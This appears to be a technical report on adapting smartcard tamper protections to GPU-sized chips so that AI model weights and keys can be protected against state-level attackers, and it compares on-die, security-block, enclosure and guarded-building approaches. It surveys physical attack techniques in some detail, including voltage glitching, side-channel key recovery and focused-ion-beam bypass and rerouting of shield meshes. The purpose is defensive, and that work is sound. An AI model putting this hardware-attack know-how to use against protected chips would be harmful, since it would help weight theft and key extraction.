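# Smartcard Tamper Protection on GPU-Sized Chips

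## Physical attacks on chips, and how a smartcard chip differs from a GPU

Tamper protection is the part of chip design that deals with attackers who have physical access to the chip. Most computer security assumes that attackers reach a machine through its software or network connection, but the person holding a bank card or SIM card may be the attacker. Over several decades, makers of these cards have therefore developed small chips, called secure elements, that detect physical interference and keep their keys secret. Hardware security modules (HSMs) do the same job on a larger scale, inside a tamper-detecting housing.

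The graphics processing units (GPUs) that train and run large AI models also hold secrets. These are the keys used to prove the processor's identity and encrypt its traffic, and the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Data-centre staff, contractors or a foreign intelligence service might get physical access to a GPU, so engineers have reason to ask which smartcard defences would work on a GPU and what they would cost. No published design puts the full set of smartcard defences on a GPU-sized die, so any cost estimate for a GPU is extrapolated from smaller chips.

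### Four families of attack

A chip is a thin slab of silicon, the die, with transistors on one face and layers of metal wiring above them. In a probing attack, the attacker opens the package, exposes the wiring and lowers a fine needle onto a wire that carries a secret, such as a memory bus. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok et al., 2024), a review of attacks on AI accelerators, classes this attack as fully invasive and notes that it can recover the contents of specific memory locations. Smartcard makers defend against probing with an active shield, a mesh of wires over the circuit that carries changing signals and raises an alarm if someone cuts or reroutes a wire.

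Fault injection makes the chip miscalculate. Between two ticks of the chip's clock, a signal has to pass through a chain of gates and settle before the next storage element records it. A brief drop in supply voltage slows the gates, and a shortened clock cycle gives them less time, so either can make the storage element record a wrong value. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats voltage and clock glitches as functionally the same attack. A well-timed error can make a processor skip the instruction that checks a firmware signature. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil affects a smaller area of the chip, and a laser can flip a single bit once the attacker has removed the packaging.

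Fault-injection equipment is cheap by the standards of chip-making. Liu and colleagues estimate that equipment for voltage or clock glitching costs $50 to $600, with a 1.4% success rate. Electromagnetic pulse equipment costs $4,000 to more than $10,000 and succeeds about 2% of the time, while laser equipment costs $500 to more than $50,000 and succeeds nearly 100% of the time. These rates come from separate experiments, so they are not directly comparable, and even a 1.4% rate can be enough for an attacker who can retry thousands of times. Smartcard makers defend against faults by installing detectors for abnormal voltage, clock, light, temperature and electromagnetic fields, and by storing important values redundantly so that a flipped bit can be detected.

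A side channel leaks information without the attacker interfering with the chip. Transistors draw current mostly when they switch, so a circuit's power draw depends slightly on the data inside it. The attacker records the power during many encryptions, guesses one byte of the key, predicts the power draw under that guess and checks the prediction against the recordings. A byte has 256 possible values, so a 16-byte key takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, compared with 2<sup>128</sup> for a blind search. Attackers can also use electromagnetic emissions and timing, and Lee and colleagues cite cases of remote side-channel attacks through software meant for power monitoring. Smartcards break the link between power and data, either by mixing random numbers into the calculation (masking) or by carrying each bit on two complementary wires (dual-rail logic).

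In the last family of attacks, the attacker studies or alters the circuit itself. An attacker can recover a chip's complete layout by grinding it away layer by layer under a microscope. A focused ion beam, which chip-makers use for repairs, can cut a wire or deposit a new one, for example to reconnect a disabled test mode. Smartcard makers encrypt and scramble the chip's memories, and spread each security setting over several bits so that a single edit cannot switch it off.

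Tropic Square's datasheet *TROPIC01* (2025) describes a secure element that combines these measures and whose design is largely open to inspection. The chip has an active metal shield; glitch, laser and electromagnetic detectors; voltage monitors; and a temperature sensor. It runs two processor cores in lock-step, so that a fault in one causes a mismatch. Its cryptographic engines use masking and take a constant number of clock cycles, and its internal clock varies at random. When a sensor fires, the chip can drop its session and ignore all commands until the next power cycle. Independent schemes grade such chips. Microchip, for example, advertises a "JIL High" rating for one of its own, under a method that scores attacks on smartcards by the effort they take.

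### Where the secrets sit in a running accelerator

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues traced the keys in NVIDIA's H100 data-centre GPU by intercepting communication between its drivers and the hardware and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. They studied confidential computing, a mode in which the GPU takes encrypted work from a protected virtual machine and shuts out the server's owner.

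NVIDIA burns a device identity key into fuses on each H100 during manufacture, and only a small processor on the die, SEC2, can read it. At start-up the GPU combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key. It uses that key to sign a report that lets the customer's software check that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware. A second processor, the GSP, then agrees a master secret with the driver on the CPU side. The two sides derive 44 session keys from this secret: six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU's memory. A third processor checks firmware signatures at boot, and some boards carry a separate Microchip controller that also checks them. The "security block" of a GPU is a group of small processors and encryption engines, and some of the keys are outside it, in the copy engines. Gu and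 colleagues found signs in the driver code that NVIDIA is concentrating more of the start-up work in SEC2 from the Blackwell generation onwards.

The weights take a longer route, crossing the link from the CPU in encrypted form before a copy engine decrypts them into a protected region of the GPU's own memory. They stay decrypted from then on because the GPU can only work on plaintext. This memory is HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which consists of stacks of DRAM beside the GPU dies in the same package. The weights then pass from HBM into a cache that the whole GPU shares, into the registers and local memories of the compute blocks, and finally into the matrix units that multiply them with the user's data. NVIDIA's description of the Blackwell Ultra GPU lists 160 compute blocks with four matrix units each, so plaintext weights are present across most of the silicon.

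A model's weights also move constantly from memory to the processor. Blackwell Ultra has 288 GB of HBM and reads it at up to 8 TB per second, fast enough to read the entire memory in 36 milliseconds. When a model generates text, the GPU has to fetch weights again for token after token. NVIDIA's 2026 account of the newer Rubin GPU describes this process as bound by the memory subsystem. An attacker who tapped the memory wires would see the same values many times a second and could use the repeats to correct reading errors.

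### Why protecting a key differs from protecting weights

A key is tiny and can stay in one place. In TROPIC01, even the main processor can't access the encryption keys. Dedicated wires carry them to the engines, which discard them after each calculation. A designer can surround such a small circuit with sensors and run it slowly. Model weights can't be protected this way, because using them means sending them all over the chip at full speed. A model of 300 billion parameters, which NVIDIA gives as an example of what fits in Blackwell Ultra's memory, occupies about 1.2 trillion bits at four bits per weight, nearly five billion times as many as a 256-bit key.

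A GPU's size partly helps the defender. Lee and colleagues point out that accelerators run on a fixed schedule, so timing reveals only coarse patterns, and that a power or electromagnetic probe picks up the blurred sum of many arithmetic units at once. Because there is so much to recover, attackers who rely on side channels mostly settle for the model's architecture rather than the individual weights. But the blurring does not protect against an attacker who taps the HBM interface, where the values pass unencrypted.

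Published threat models tend to assume that such a tap is unrealistic. Lee and colleagues report that some treat HBM inside the package as trustworthy because there is no exposed bus to snoop on. NVIDIA's confidential computing excludes attacks that open the package, which Gu and colleagues explain are difficult and likely to destroy the silicon because the packaging is dense. That is a good reason to discount a thief with one GPU. It is a weaker reason to discount the most capable states, the adversary considered in Security Level 5 (SL5), because an operator loads the same weights onto many GPUs and an attacker could ruin several before succeeding on one.

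Protecting the weights also depends on protecting the keys. Someone who extracts the right session keys can decrypt recorded traffic between the CPU and GPU, including the weights. Someone who extracts a device identity key could sign certificates for a counterfeit GPU, and a customer's software would send it the weights until NVIDIA revoked the certificate. Even perfect key protection would leave the weights in plaintext in HBM and on the die.

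### How manufacturers build and mount the two chips

Manufacturers typically glue the back of a smartcard die to a carrier and run thin bond wires from pads along the die's edge to the outside contacts. The front, which holds the transistors and wiring, faces outwards under a layer of resin. An attacker who dissolves the resin exposes the top metal layer, so the shield goes there. The surrounding circuitry is also simple. NXP's *SE050 Datasheet* describes a secure element as an auxiliary device attached to a host controller, and Tropic Square's *Industrial IoT Devices* page specifies one 3.3-volt supply and three capacitors for TROPIC01.

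A data-centre GPU die is mounted face down, the opposite way from a smartcard chip. Tiny solder bumps across its whole front side serve as its contacts, an arrangement called flip-chip mounting. They let current enter all over the die through short vertical paths, since wires from the edge could not carry enough. Beneath the dies is an interposer, a layer with fine wiring that connects the GPU dies to each other and to the HBM stacks. Below that are the package substrate and the circuit board. On top, a thin heat-conducting layer separates the bare silicon of the back side from a cold plate, a metal block with coolant running through it.

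This orientation causes two problems for the smartcard scheme. Removing the cold plate exposes the back of the chip, which a mesh on the front does not cover, and silicon transmits enough infrared light for an attacker to probe the circuits optically through it. On the front, bumps and power wiring already occupy the upper metal layers that a smartcard designer would use for the mesh.

Die size also constrains protection, because the dies in NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs cannot grow and any protective circuit of substantial size has to displace compute. Lithography machines print a chip's pattern one field at a time, and their optics set a maximum die size called the reticle limit (All About Circuits). On standard machines the field measures 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square mm, and a magazine article carried by Readly (2024) considers anything above 800 square mm to be effectively at the limit. NVIDIA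 states that all Blackwell products use two reticle-limited dies, joined by a link of 10 TB per second. Lynskey's *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, a weaker source because it is a personal site, puts each die at about 800 square mm. Notebookcheck gives 3.3 times the reticle size for Blackwell and 4 times for Rubin, or about 2,800 and 3,400 square mm, which is consistent with measuring the whole interposer with its memory stacks.

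### The two chips in numbers

Vendors omit several relevant figures from their public documents. TROPIC01's datasheet, an engineering draft, leaves the operating currents blank and gives no die area, though the die must fit in a 4 by 4 mm package. Arrow, a distributor, lists another security chip in a 3 by 3 mm package. Published currents are usually for sleep mode, such as the 130 nanoamperes in Microchip's *Cryptographic Authentication Device with Secure Hardware-Based Key Storage*. The closest published figure to a lifetime is how long the memory keeps its data, which is 10 years for the chip Arrow lists and up to 15 years in SEALSQ's *QVaultTPM 185 Datasheet*. NVIDIA's description of Blackwell Ultra gives its maximum power but no clock speed, supply current or price. Table entries marked "estimate" use assumed values that are plausible for such chips.

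| | Secure element | Two-die GPU (Blackwell Ultra) | GPU relative to secure element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die area | Under 16 mm², the size of the package (Tropic Square); estimate: 4 mm² | About 1,600 mm² for both dies (Lynskey) | At least 100 times; estimate: 400 times |
| Power | Estimate: 0.06 W (20 mA at 3 V) | Up to 1,400 W (NVIDIA) | Estimate: 23,000 times |
| Supply current | Estimate: 0.02 A | Estimate: 1,250 A (1,000 W in the dies at 0.8 V) | Estimate: 60,000 times |
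| Process node | Estimate: 28 nm or older, because of the flash memory on the chip | TSMC 4NP, a 4 nm-class process (NVIDIA) | Several generations newer |
| Clock | Estimate: 50 MHz | Estimate: 2 GHz | Estimate: 40 times |
| Packaging | 4 × 4 mm, 32 contacts (Tropic Square) | Two flip-chip dies and eight HBM stacks on an interposer; liquid-cooled in rack systems | n/a |
| Unit price | Under €20, the price of the cheapest board with the chip on it (Tropic Square) | Estimate: €30,000 | Estimate: at least 1,500 times |
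| Lifetime in the field | 10 to 15 years of data retention (Arrow, SEALSQ) | Estimate: 5 years | Estimate: a third to a half |

The GPU has enough room for one well-protected corner. A complete secure element of 4 square mm, copied onto the GPU without shrinking, would take up 0.25% of the two dies, and even one as large as the full 16 square mm package would take up 1%. But a defence that has to cover all the silicon needs at least 100 times the area that it needs on a smartcard, and probably several hundred times.

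From a smartcard chip to a GPU, current grows about 150 times as much as area on these estimates. A countermeasure that doubles the power draw of a secure element adds 60 milliwatts, which hardly anyone would notice. The same countermeasure across the GPU's logic would add about a kilowatt. Sensing is also harder on the GPU, where a sensor designed to detect small dips in a 20-milliampere supply would have to work beside circuits that switch hundreds of amperes on and off as the workload changes. These conclusions would hold even if the assumed currents were wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

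Heat limits what can go on the exposed back side of the GPU dies. They give off about 0.6 watts per square mm, roughly 40 times the secure element's 0.015. A secure element could sit under a thick layer of resin or an extra sheet of sensors without overheating, but anything between the GPU's silicon and its cold plate has to conduct heat very well.

Price and lifetime affect how a chip should respond to an alarm. A bank can replace a card that locks itself by mistake for a few euros, but a false alarm that disables a GPU means losing hardware worth tens of thousands and interrupting the job running on it. A GPU's shorter service life helps a little, since its sensors have fewer years to drift.

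The area ratio is the same for Rubin, Blackwell's successor, because NVIDIA again uses two reticle-limited dies. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports a 3 nm process and 336 billion transistors, 1.6 times Blackwell's 208 billion. Memory bandwidth rises from 8 to 22 TB per second, so plaintext weights cross the interposer almost three times as fast.

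## Four views on how much of the accelerator to protect

Proposals for protecting AI accelerators against physical attack differ mainly in how much of the hardware they protect. The broadest cover the compute dies and their memory. Narrower ones cover only the security block, the small part of the chip that stores keys and checks firmware. Others leave the silicon unchanged and either seal the package or module in a tamper-responding enclosure or rely on guards and locked rooms. An operator can combine these approaches, but each takes money and design time, so vendors and their customers have to decide which to build first.

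### The adversary at Security Level 5

For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels for AI companies, each matched to a class of attacker. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), describes a system that could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND also listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including defeating a device's physical security, an armed break-in and a military takeover.

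The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is turning this level into a standard, with help from engineers at AI companies, government security specialists and data-centre operators. It published a preliminary draft, version 0.1, in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the adversary as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They can use state infrastructure and access that their institutions have built up over decades. The draft mainly concerns a company close to automating AI research, whose models a rival state would have strong reasons to steal.

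Equipment costs hardly matter to attackers with such a budget. They could get GPUs of the same type elsewhere and practise on them before the attack. At an estimated €30,000 per GPU, ruining a hundred would cost €3 million, well under 1% of the budget. RAND also warns against estimating an attack's cost as if the attacker started from nothing, because states reuse tools and skills from earlier operations. Adding a few million dollars to the cost of an attack therefore achieves little at SL5. A defence has to make the attack likely to fail or expose it while it is under way.

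The experts RAND interviewed disagreed on whether any defence would be enough. Some thought the measures for Security Level 3 (SL3), which covers criminal groups and insiders, would stop every attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The group of attackers may also grow. According to an IFP essay that proposes a national sprint towards SL5, AI models are likely to strengthen adversaries with fewer resources.

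### Protecting the compute dies and memory

The argument for protecting the whole chip is that the weights are in plaintext there while the GPU works. The better an operator encrypts everything else, the more attractive the GPU becomes as a target. Thiergart and colleagues make this argument for compute cores. They require tamper protection wherever confidential data is in plaintext, not only in the components that hold the keys. On a GPU, this would include the compute blocks, the shared cache and the HBM.

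The draft builds on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, and keeps its numbering. These are the controls most relevant to physical attacks on accelerators. Most apply to "Weight Enclaves", the isolated parts of the network that hold the most sensitive models.

| Control | What it protects | What the draft requires |
|---|---|---|
| SC-28(3) | Keys | A dedicated secure element for the keys used in attestation and encrypted data paths, which the host computer cannot access |
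| SR-9 | Compute cores, memory and any other place with plaintext | "Comprehensive" tamper protection, with mechanisms left to a risk assessment |
| SR-9(1) | The chip before delivery | Anti-tamper technology during design, manufacturing and integration |
| SR-5(2) | Delivered accelerators | Tests on a sample, covering memory isolation, attestation and firmware checks |
| SR-10 | Critical hardware before and during use | Physical inspection, for example with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests |
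| SC-8(1) | Links between accelerators | Encryption in hardware |
| SA-4 | Racks | Shielding of 100 decibels from 1 kHz to 10 GHz |
| PE-2(3), PE-3(8), PE-19(1) | The building | Two cleared people present at all times, interlocking doors, radio shielding and power conditioning |

None of these controls explains how to protect a compute core. SR-9, in section 3.8 of the draft, comes closest. It calls for mechanisms that detect tampering, and the response may include zeroization, the deliberate erasure of secrets. Section 3.4, on physical protection, covers only the facility. Only one of the open questions in Appendix A relates even indirectly to accelerator tamper protection, namely whether accelerators that meet the hardware requirements will arrive in time. The acceptance tests in SR-5(2) don't mention tamper sensors either, so a buyer could follow that control without checking whether a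 GPU responds to an attack.

Version 0.1 is a first draft that concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, and its SR-9 can be read in two ways. If SR-9 is a rule about coverage, a sealed enclosure around the whole module could satisfy it. The procurement control, SA-4, suggests that the protection belongs in the chip itself, because it lists tamper protection among the features that vendors must design into the silicon before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. A guarded building would not satisfy either reading.

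The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, two to three years after the draft appeared. That leaves vendors little time to adapt smartcard defences to a leading-edge process, fit them around the compute logic and show that they work.

RAND's benchmarks address accelerator hardware mainly through confidential computing, which they include from Security Level 4 upwards. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the strategic next step for protecting weights, although RAND considered it unready for production in mid-2024. For Security Level 5 (SL5), RAND adds measures against side channels, such as injected noise and time delays, and formal verification of key hardware components (mathematical proof that a circuit matches its specification). Noise can hide a power signature and formal verification can rule out design errors, but neither would stop an attacker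 from reading data off a memory wire with a probe needle.

RAND also recommends developing devices similar to hardware security modules (HSMs), with an interface specialised for machine learning. They would hold the weights and give out only the model's answers, much as an ordinary HSM holds a key and gives out only the results of using it. Engineers could build such a device as a hardened die or as a sealed module, so the recommendation supports protecting weights in use but leaves open where the boundary should go. RAND judged SL5 as a whole to be unachievable in 2024 and expected reaching it to require help from the national security community.

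### Hardening the block that holds the keys

Chip designers who would protect only the security block can cite decades of smartcard experience and the tiny share of the GPU's silicon that a complete secure element would occupy. Independent laboratories can also test the result against a protection profile, which sets out the threats that a type of product must resist. Eurosmart's *Secure Sub-System in System-on-Chip (3S in SoC) Protection Profile* (2022) covers a secure element built into a larger chip. Infineon, NXP, Qualcomm, Samsung and other members of Eurosmart, a digital security trade body, developed it, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security certified it. A draft European standard, *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), also covers integrated and embedded secure elements, as well as separate chips.

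A stolen identity key is also more useful to an attacker than access to one GPU's memory, because a counterfeit GPU can use the key anywhere. Tapping memory requires physical access to a particular machine while it runs, and one machine may not be enough. According to RAND, the weights of frontier models take up terabytes. A two-terabyte model would fill at least seven Blackwell Ultra GPUs, and an attacker would have to tap every GPU holding part of the model to get all of it.

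Some designers would also move the checking logic onto the GPU die. If a separate controller on the circuit board checks the firmware, an attacker can disconnect it, replace it or feed it false signals. If the checker is on the same die as the compute logic, the attacker has to edit the silicon to separate them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) treats integrated and retrofitted hardware changes as separate options. Retrofitting can start with existing GPUs, while integration has to wait for a new die. NVIDIA has already partly done this, since its SEC2 processor is on the GPU die and appears to be taking over more of the start-up work.

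The SL5 draft partly supports this approach. SC-28(3) requires a secure element that the host computer cannot access, and gives identity keys burned into fuses as an example of what anchors the chip's identity. Keeping out host software is easier than keeping out an attacker with a laser, and the draft covers physical resistance separately, in SR-9. It also treats the security block as only one of the places that need protection, since a secure element does not protect weights that are already in HBM.

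### Enclosing the package or module

A third group of designers would put the boundary around the finished hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing each AI chip, all of its memory and an added "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure. One enclosure could also hold several AI chips that share a guarantee processor. The guarantee processor signs claims about the work the chips have done, and its firmware can enforce rules on what they may do. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a detection system wipes the secrets on both kinds of chip, including the signing key. Optionally, the system can also disable the AI chip permanently by blowing many microscopic fuses on it.

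The proposal, known as FlexHEG, comes from a three-part study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. One part deals with international treaties on AI development, under which other parties may need to check the owner of the chips. The owner's own guards would not reassure them. A sealed device that destroys its signing key when someone opens it could provide evidence that doesn't depend on the owner's honesty.

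An enclosure also has practical advantages for protecting weights. It covers both faces of the dies, the HBM stacks and the wiring between them, and it takes no area from the compute logic. Its sensors detect breaks in a wall, which have little to do with the GPU's workload. HSM makers already build such housings, but for hardware that gives off much less heat.

The enclosure is difficult to build because a GPU needs more than a kilowatt of power, coolant to carry the heat away and fast data links to its neighbours, and each of these needs an opening. An attacker outside can still measure the current in the supply cable, so the GPU still needs side-channel defences. If several GPUs share one enclosure, a single false alarm could wipe or disable all of them.

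### Guarding the building

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode currently excludes attacks that open the package, which leaves whoever operates the GPU to defend against them. Thiergart and colleagues, citing NVIDIA's documents among their sources, say more broadly that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. That may be too broad for NVIDIA, because encrypting the link between CPU and GPU also protects against someone who attaches a probe to it. On either account, NVIDIA does not undertake to stop an attacker who places a needle on the memory wiring.

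NVIDIA has commercial reasons to draw the line there. It sells the same dies to many customers, and area used for tamper sensors would reduce the compute available to all of them. An AI company that needs SL5 security can pay for guards itself, start now, and protect GPUs of any make. The physical controls in the SL5 draft draw on ICD 705, the US standard for rooms that hold sensitive intelligence. Only people with the highest level of clearance may enter unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else needs an escort who logs what they do. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from these rooms, and requires rack shielding that cuts the power of a radio signal ten-billion-fold.

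The draft gives guards five minutes to respond to an intrusion alarm where people keep sensitive material in the open, and 15 minutes where they lock it in approved containers. An intruder would probably need much longer to remove a cold plate, expose the die and find the right wires. The GPU would also have to keep running, with other cooling, because HBM loses its contents soon after the power goes off. An intruder who unplugs and steals a GPU gets the keys in its fuses, but normally not the weights.

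Guards are less effective against people who are allowed in the room. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. The two-person rule fails if both people work for the attacker. Guards also can't see a device someone hid inside a package before delivery, so the draft calls for inspection as well. They may not be able to hold a building against an army either. RAND cautions that extra spending on one kind of defence does not make up for a gap in another. This is the main argument against relying on the building alone, and it applies equally to relying on the chip alone.

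### The cruxes

How much of the accelerator to protect depends largely on whether an operator must protect only keys or also weights in use. A hardened security block that takes up less than 1% of the silicon is enough to protect keys. Protecting weights while the GPU is computing requires a defence that covers or surrounds both dies and the HBM. Whether weights need that protection depends on whether a capable state could tap memory or probe compute logic on a running GPU, and do so on every GPU that holds a different part of the model.

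The choice of defence also depends on which side of the die the attacker reaches. If the easier route is through the bare silicon under the cold plate, a mesh over the wiring could take up valuable space and leave that route open. An enclosure protects both sides, provided the openings for coolant and cables don't let the attacker in.

A sensor on the die that is sensitive enough to detect a deliberate glitch may also react to an ordinary change in workload. If designers can't separate the two, they will have to confine the sensors to an electrically quiet area with its own power supply, which favours hardening the security block.

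A correct alarm helps only if the chip can erase its secrets before the attacker reads them or cuts the power. Wiping a 256-bit key takes very little time. Overwriting all the HBM would take at least 36 milliseconds, and the GPU needs power and working memory controllers throughout. Erasure also has to be safe when the alarm is false. If an operator has 100,000 GPUs and each raises a false alarm once a century on average, the operator would face about 1,000 false alarms a year. Each would interrupt a job if the response only wipes keys, but if it blows fuses, the losses would come to about €30 million a year at the estimated price.

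Cost is the remaining point of dispute, partly because a different party pays for each approach. On-die protection uses silicon area, may reduce the share of working chips, and raises the price of every GPU sold, including those for customers with no interest in SL5. An enclosure adds cost per module and makes repairs harder. Guards and shielded rooms add cost per site, which a large data centre can spread over many GPUs. A vendor could make a separate hardened version for the few operators who need one, but those operators would have to pay for all of the design work.

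## Shield meshes over the die's wiring

An active shield has to cover whatever it protects, so its cost depends on how much of the die the designer wants to protect. On a GPU, the cost also depends on how much of the top metal the power wiring leaves free.

### From bit pattern to alarm

In a shield mesh, a pattern generator at one edge of the protected area produces a stream of bits. Drivers send the bits across the area along closely spaced wires in the top metal layer. A copy of the same bits travels through a lower layer, and at the far edge a comparator checks each wire's bits against the copy. If someone has cut a wire, shorted it to a neighbour or tied it to a fixed voltage, its bits no longer match the copy and the comparator raises an alarm. The chip can then reset itself or erase its secrets.

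The shield can test its mesh slowly. Editing a chip takes hours, usually with the power off, so the shield only needs to detect the damage soon after the attacker switches the chip back on. Briais, Cioranesco and colleagues also note in *Random Active Shield* (2012) that a shield does not need a fast test, which helps because its long wires are slow to charge.

### How a focused ion beam gets past the mesh

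An attacker can use a focused ion beam to drill a narrow hole down to a target wire and fill it with metal, which brings the signal to the surface where a needle can reach it. Because the machine is used to repair chips, it has to be at least as precise as the manufacturing process. Wang, Shi and colleagues point out in *Probing Assessment Framework and Evaluation of Anti-probing Solutions* that attackers can rent time on one or buy one cheaply second-hand.

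The simplest way past a mesh is to drill between its wires, known as a bypass attack. Its success depends on the hole's aspect ratio, which is its depth divided by its diameter. Wang and colleagues calculate the highest aspect ratio that a mesh can withstand as

R = D / (P − W − 2M − 2S)

Here D is the depth from the mesh to the target wire, P is the pitch (the distance between the centres of adjacent mesh wires) and W is the width of a mesh wire. M is a margin for manufacturing variation, and S is the clearance an attacker must leave to avoid disturbing the mesh. The denominator is therefore the width of the widest hole that fits between two mesh wires. The best machines reach an aspect ratio of about 10.

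A mesh protects a wire better when its pitch is finer and when the wire lies deeper beneath it. Designers have to trade one against the other, because the upper layers of a chip have wider wires and gaps. In the 32 nm design library that Wang and colleagues used, a mesh on layer 9, the highest, protects a wire on the lowest layer up to an aspect ratio of 3.3. A mesh on layer 6, with a quarter of the pitch, protects the same wire up to 9.0. The top mesh gives almost no protection to a wire on layer 8, directly below it, where the ratio is 0.46. Smaller processes benefit from finer pitches and larger processes from thicker insulation, so estimating the protection on a GPU's 4 nm-class process would require the foundry's design rules.

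An attacker who can't drill between the wires can reroute them. Connecting two points on a mesh wire that carry the same signal makes the stretch between them redundant, so the attacker can cut it without changing the bits that reach the comparator. A single wire that snakes back and forth is especially weak, because a short bridge between neighbouring stretches bypasses a whole loop. Parallel wires carrying different bits force the attacker to build a separate detour for each. Wang and colleagues found that the length of new wire needed grows in proportion to the width of the opening for a single snaking wire, but with the square of the width for parallel wires. A second mesh layer makes the job about five times longer again. Attackers can also leave the mesh alone and edit the comparator or its alarm output.

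To compare bypassing with rerouting, Wang and colleagues analysed the layout of a small chip with a processor, a signal processor and an AES encryption engine. The engine's key wires were short and low in the stack, which made them the hardest to reach by drilling but the easiest to uncover by rerouting. The 32 data-bus wires were the easiest to drill into because they were long and more than half of their wiring ran in the top three layers. The best mesh used two internal layers with wires at right angles, and it still left a considerable part of the key wires exposed. Under that mesh, uncovering all the data-bus wires would take 5.2 m of new wire, compared with 0.28 m for the key wires. A GPU moves weights over long, wide buses, so a coarse mesh would probably protect weights even less well than keys.

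These results cover only holes drilled straight down from the front. An attacker who drills at an angle can also reach wires directly beneath a mesh wire. *A Comprehensive Analysis on Vulnerability of Active Shields to Tilted Microprobing Attacks* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2018) identifies this as a particular weakness of existing shields.

### Analogue, random and encrypted meshes

A passive or analogue shield measures an electrical property of the mesh, such as its capacitance or signal delay, instead of checking bits. It needs no pattern generator and takes up less area. But it has to tolerate normal variation between chips and in their environment, and an attacker can try to stay within that tolerance. Smaller transistors and wires increase the variation between chips, and a GPU's temperature and supply voltage also change with its workload. A related circuit, the probe attempt detector,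 detects the extra capacitance of a needle on the wires that carry secrets, rather than on the mesh.

Briais and colleagues kept the digital check but hid which parts of the mesh belong to the same wire. Their program treats the available positions in the top two metal layers as points on a grid, finds a path that visits every point exactly once, and cuts the path into several interleaved wires. An attacker has to trace the wires before knowing which points to bridge. The program generated layouts for three smartcard circuits in a 130 nm process. The largest, for a DES encryption engine of 21,000 square micrometres, took 3 hours 54 minutes, and the team expected an optimised program to be about 100 times faster.

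An 800 square mm GPU die has 38,000 times the area of that engine, but designers could tile it with patches generated separately and in parallel, so computing time would not stop them. Keeping the layout secret is the bigger problem. Briais and colleagues acknowledge that random routing is no better than regular routing once the attacker knows the layout. All GPUs made from the same masks share one mesh, so an attacker with an SL5 budget could trace it on spare GPUs before touching the target.

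The bits also need to be unpredictable, because an attacker who can predict them can cut the mesh wires and feed the expected bits to the comparator. In *Cryptographically secure shields* (2014), Cioranesco, Danger and colleagues generate the bits with the lightweight cipher SIMON and send them along independent lines. They consider the design provably secure against the best invasive attacks of the time, and describe their chip as the first with a digital shield in the open literature. Ngo, Danger and colleagues later evaluated the shield's effect on performance in *Cryptographically Secure Shield for Security IPs Protection*. The number and spacing of the lines still matter, because encryption alone would not stop rerouting, where a bridge carries the genuine bits.

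A shield can also work without a clock. *Modeling an Asynchronous Circuit Dedicated to the Protection Against Physical Attacks* (Mateescu, Serwe and colleagues, 2020) analyses a patented design from Tiempo Secure. A request signal passes along a chain of small circuits and an acknowledgement returns the other way, so a break anywhere stops the acknowledgement. In their model, the shield detected every wire forced to a constant value, every realistic cut and four of six types of short circuit. The other two types join a request wire to an acknowledgement wire, which shortens the chain but leaves it working. The patent puts these wires on different layers, and the team argues that an attacker could not join them without damaging the whole chip. The proof holds for a chain of any length, which would be useful on a large die, but it covers only one attack at a time and does not cover drilling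 between the wires.

### Internal shields and published costs

*iPROBE*, by Gao, Rahman and colleagues, shields secret-carrying wires with wires the circuit already has, instead of adding a mesh. Their software gathers the secret-carrying wires into a compact area, mostly in the middle layers, and routes ordinary signal wires above and below them. It chooses shield wires that change value often, carry zeros and ones about equally, are hard for an attacker to control and are not critical to the chip's speed. Comparators check the signals on these shield wires against copies. The software places the comparators next to the secret-carrying wires, under the same shield, which makes the comparators harder to edit.

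The team also tested the method on a fabricated 65 nm chip with one shielded AES engine and one unshielded. They drilled down to six wires in each engine and compared microscope images of the holes with the layout. The holes in the shielded engine crossed shield wires, so the comparators should have detected them, but the team did not report an alarm from a running chip. Their ion beam also had an aspect ratio of about 2.3, well below the best available.

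| Source | Evidence | Process | Protected circuits | Result or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briais and colleagues | Layout | 130 nm | Three smartcard circuits, 0.010 to 0.021 mm² | Two metal layers over each circuit |
| Wang and colleagues | Layout | 32 nm | Key and bus wires in a small chip | One or two metal layers |
| Gao and colleagues | Layout | 32 nm | Four encryption circuits of about 7,000 to 19,000 gates, shielded on both sides | Delay up 0.2 to 1.0%, power 2.3 to 7.9%, area 0.6 to 1.6%, wiring 9 to 19% |
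| Gao and colleagues | Fabricated chip | 65 nm | One AES engine on a 2.8 mm² chip | Six drilled holes crossed shield wires |

A conventional shield can add far more overhead than an internal one on a small circuit. *iPROBE* (Wang, Covic and colleagues), a related presentation of the same approach, reports that an active shield on an AES engine increased delay by 10.5%, power by 440% and area by 402%. *A Layout-driven Framework to Assess Vulnerability of ICs to Microprobing Attacks* (Shi, Asadizanjani and colleagues, 2016) also calls the cost of layered meshes prohibitive.

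These percentages poorly predict the overhead on a GPU. Some of a shield's circuitry, such as the pattern generator, need not grow in proportion to the protected area, so it adds a much larger percentage to a tiny encryption engine. The low overheads of internal shields don't apply directly to a GPU either. Gao and colleagues protected between 80 and 496 wires per circuit, but a GPU would have many more to protect because most of its compute logic handles weights.

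### A mesh over an 800 square mm die

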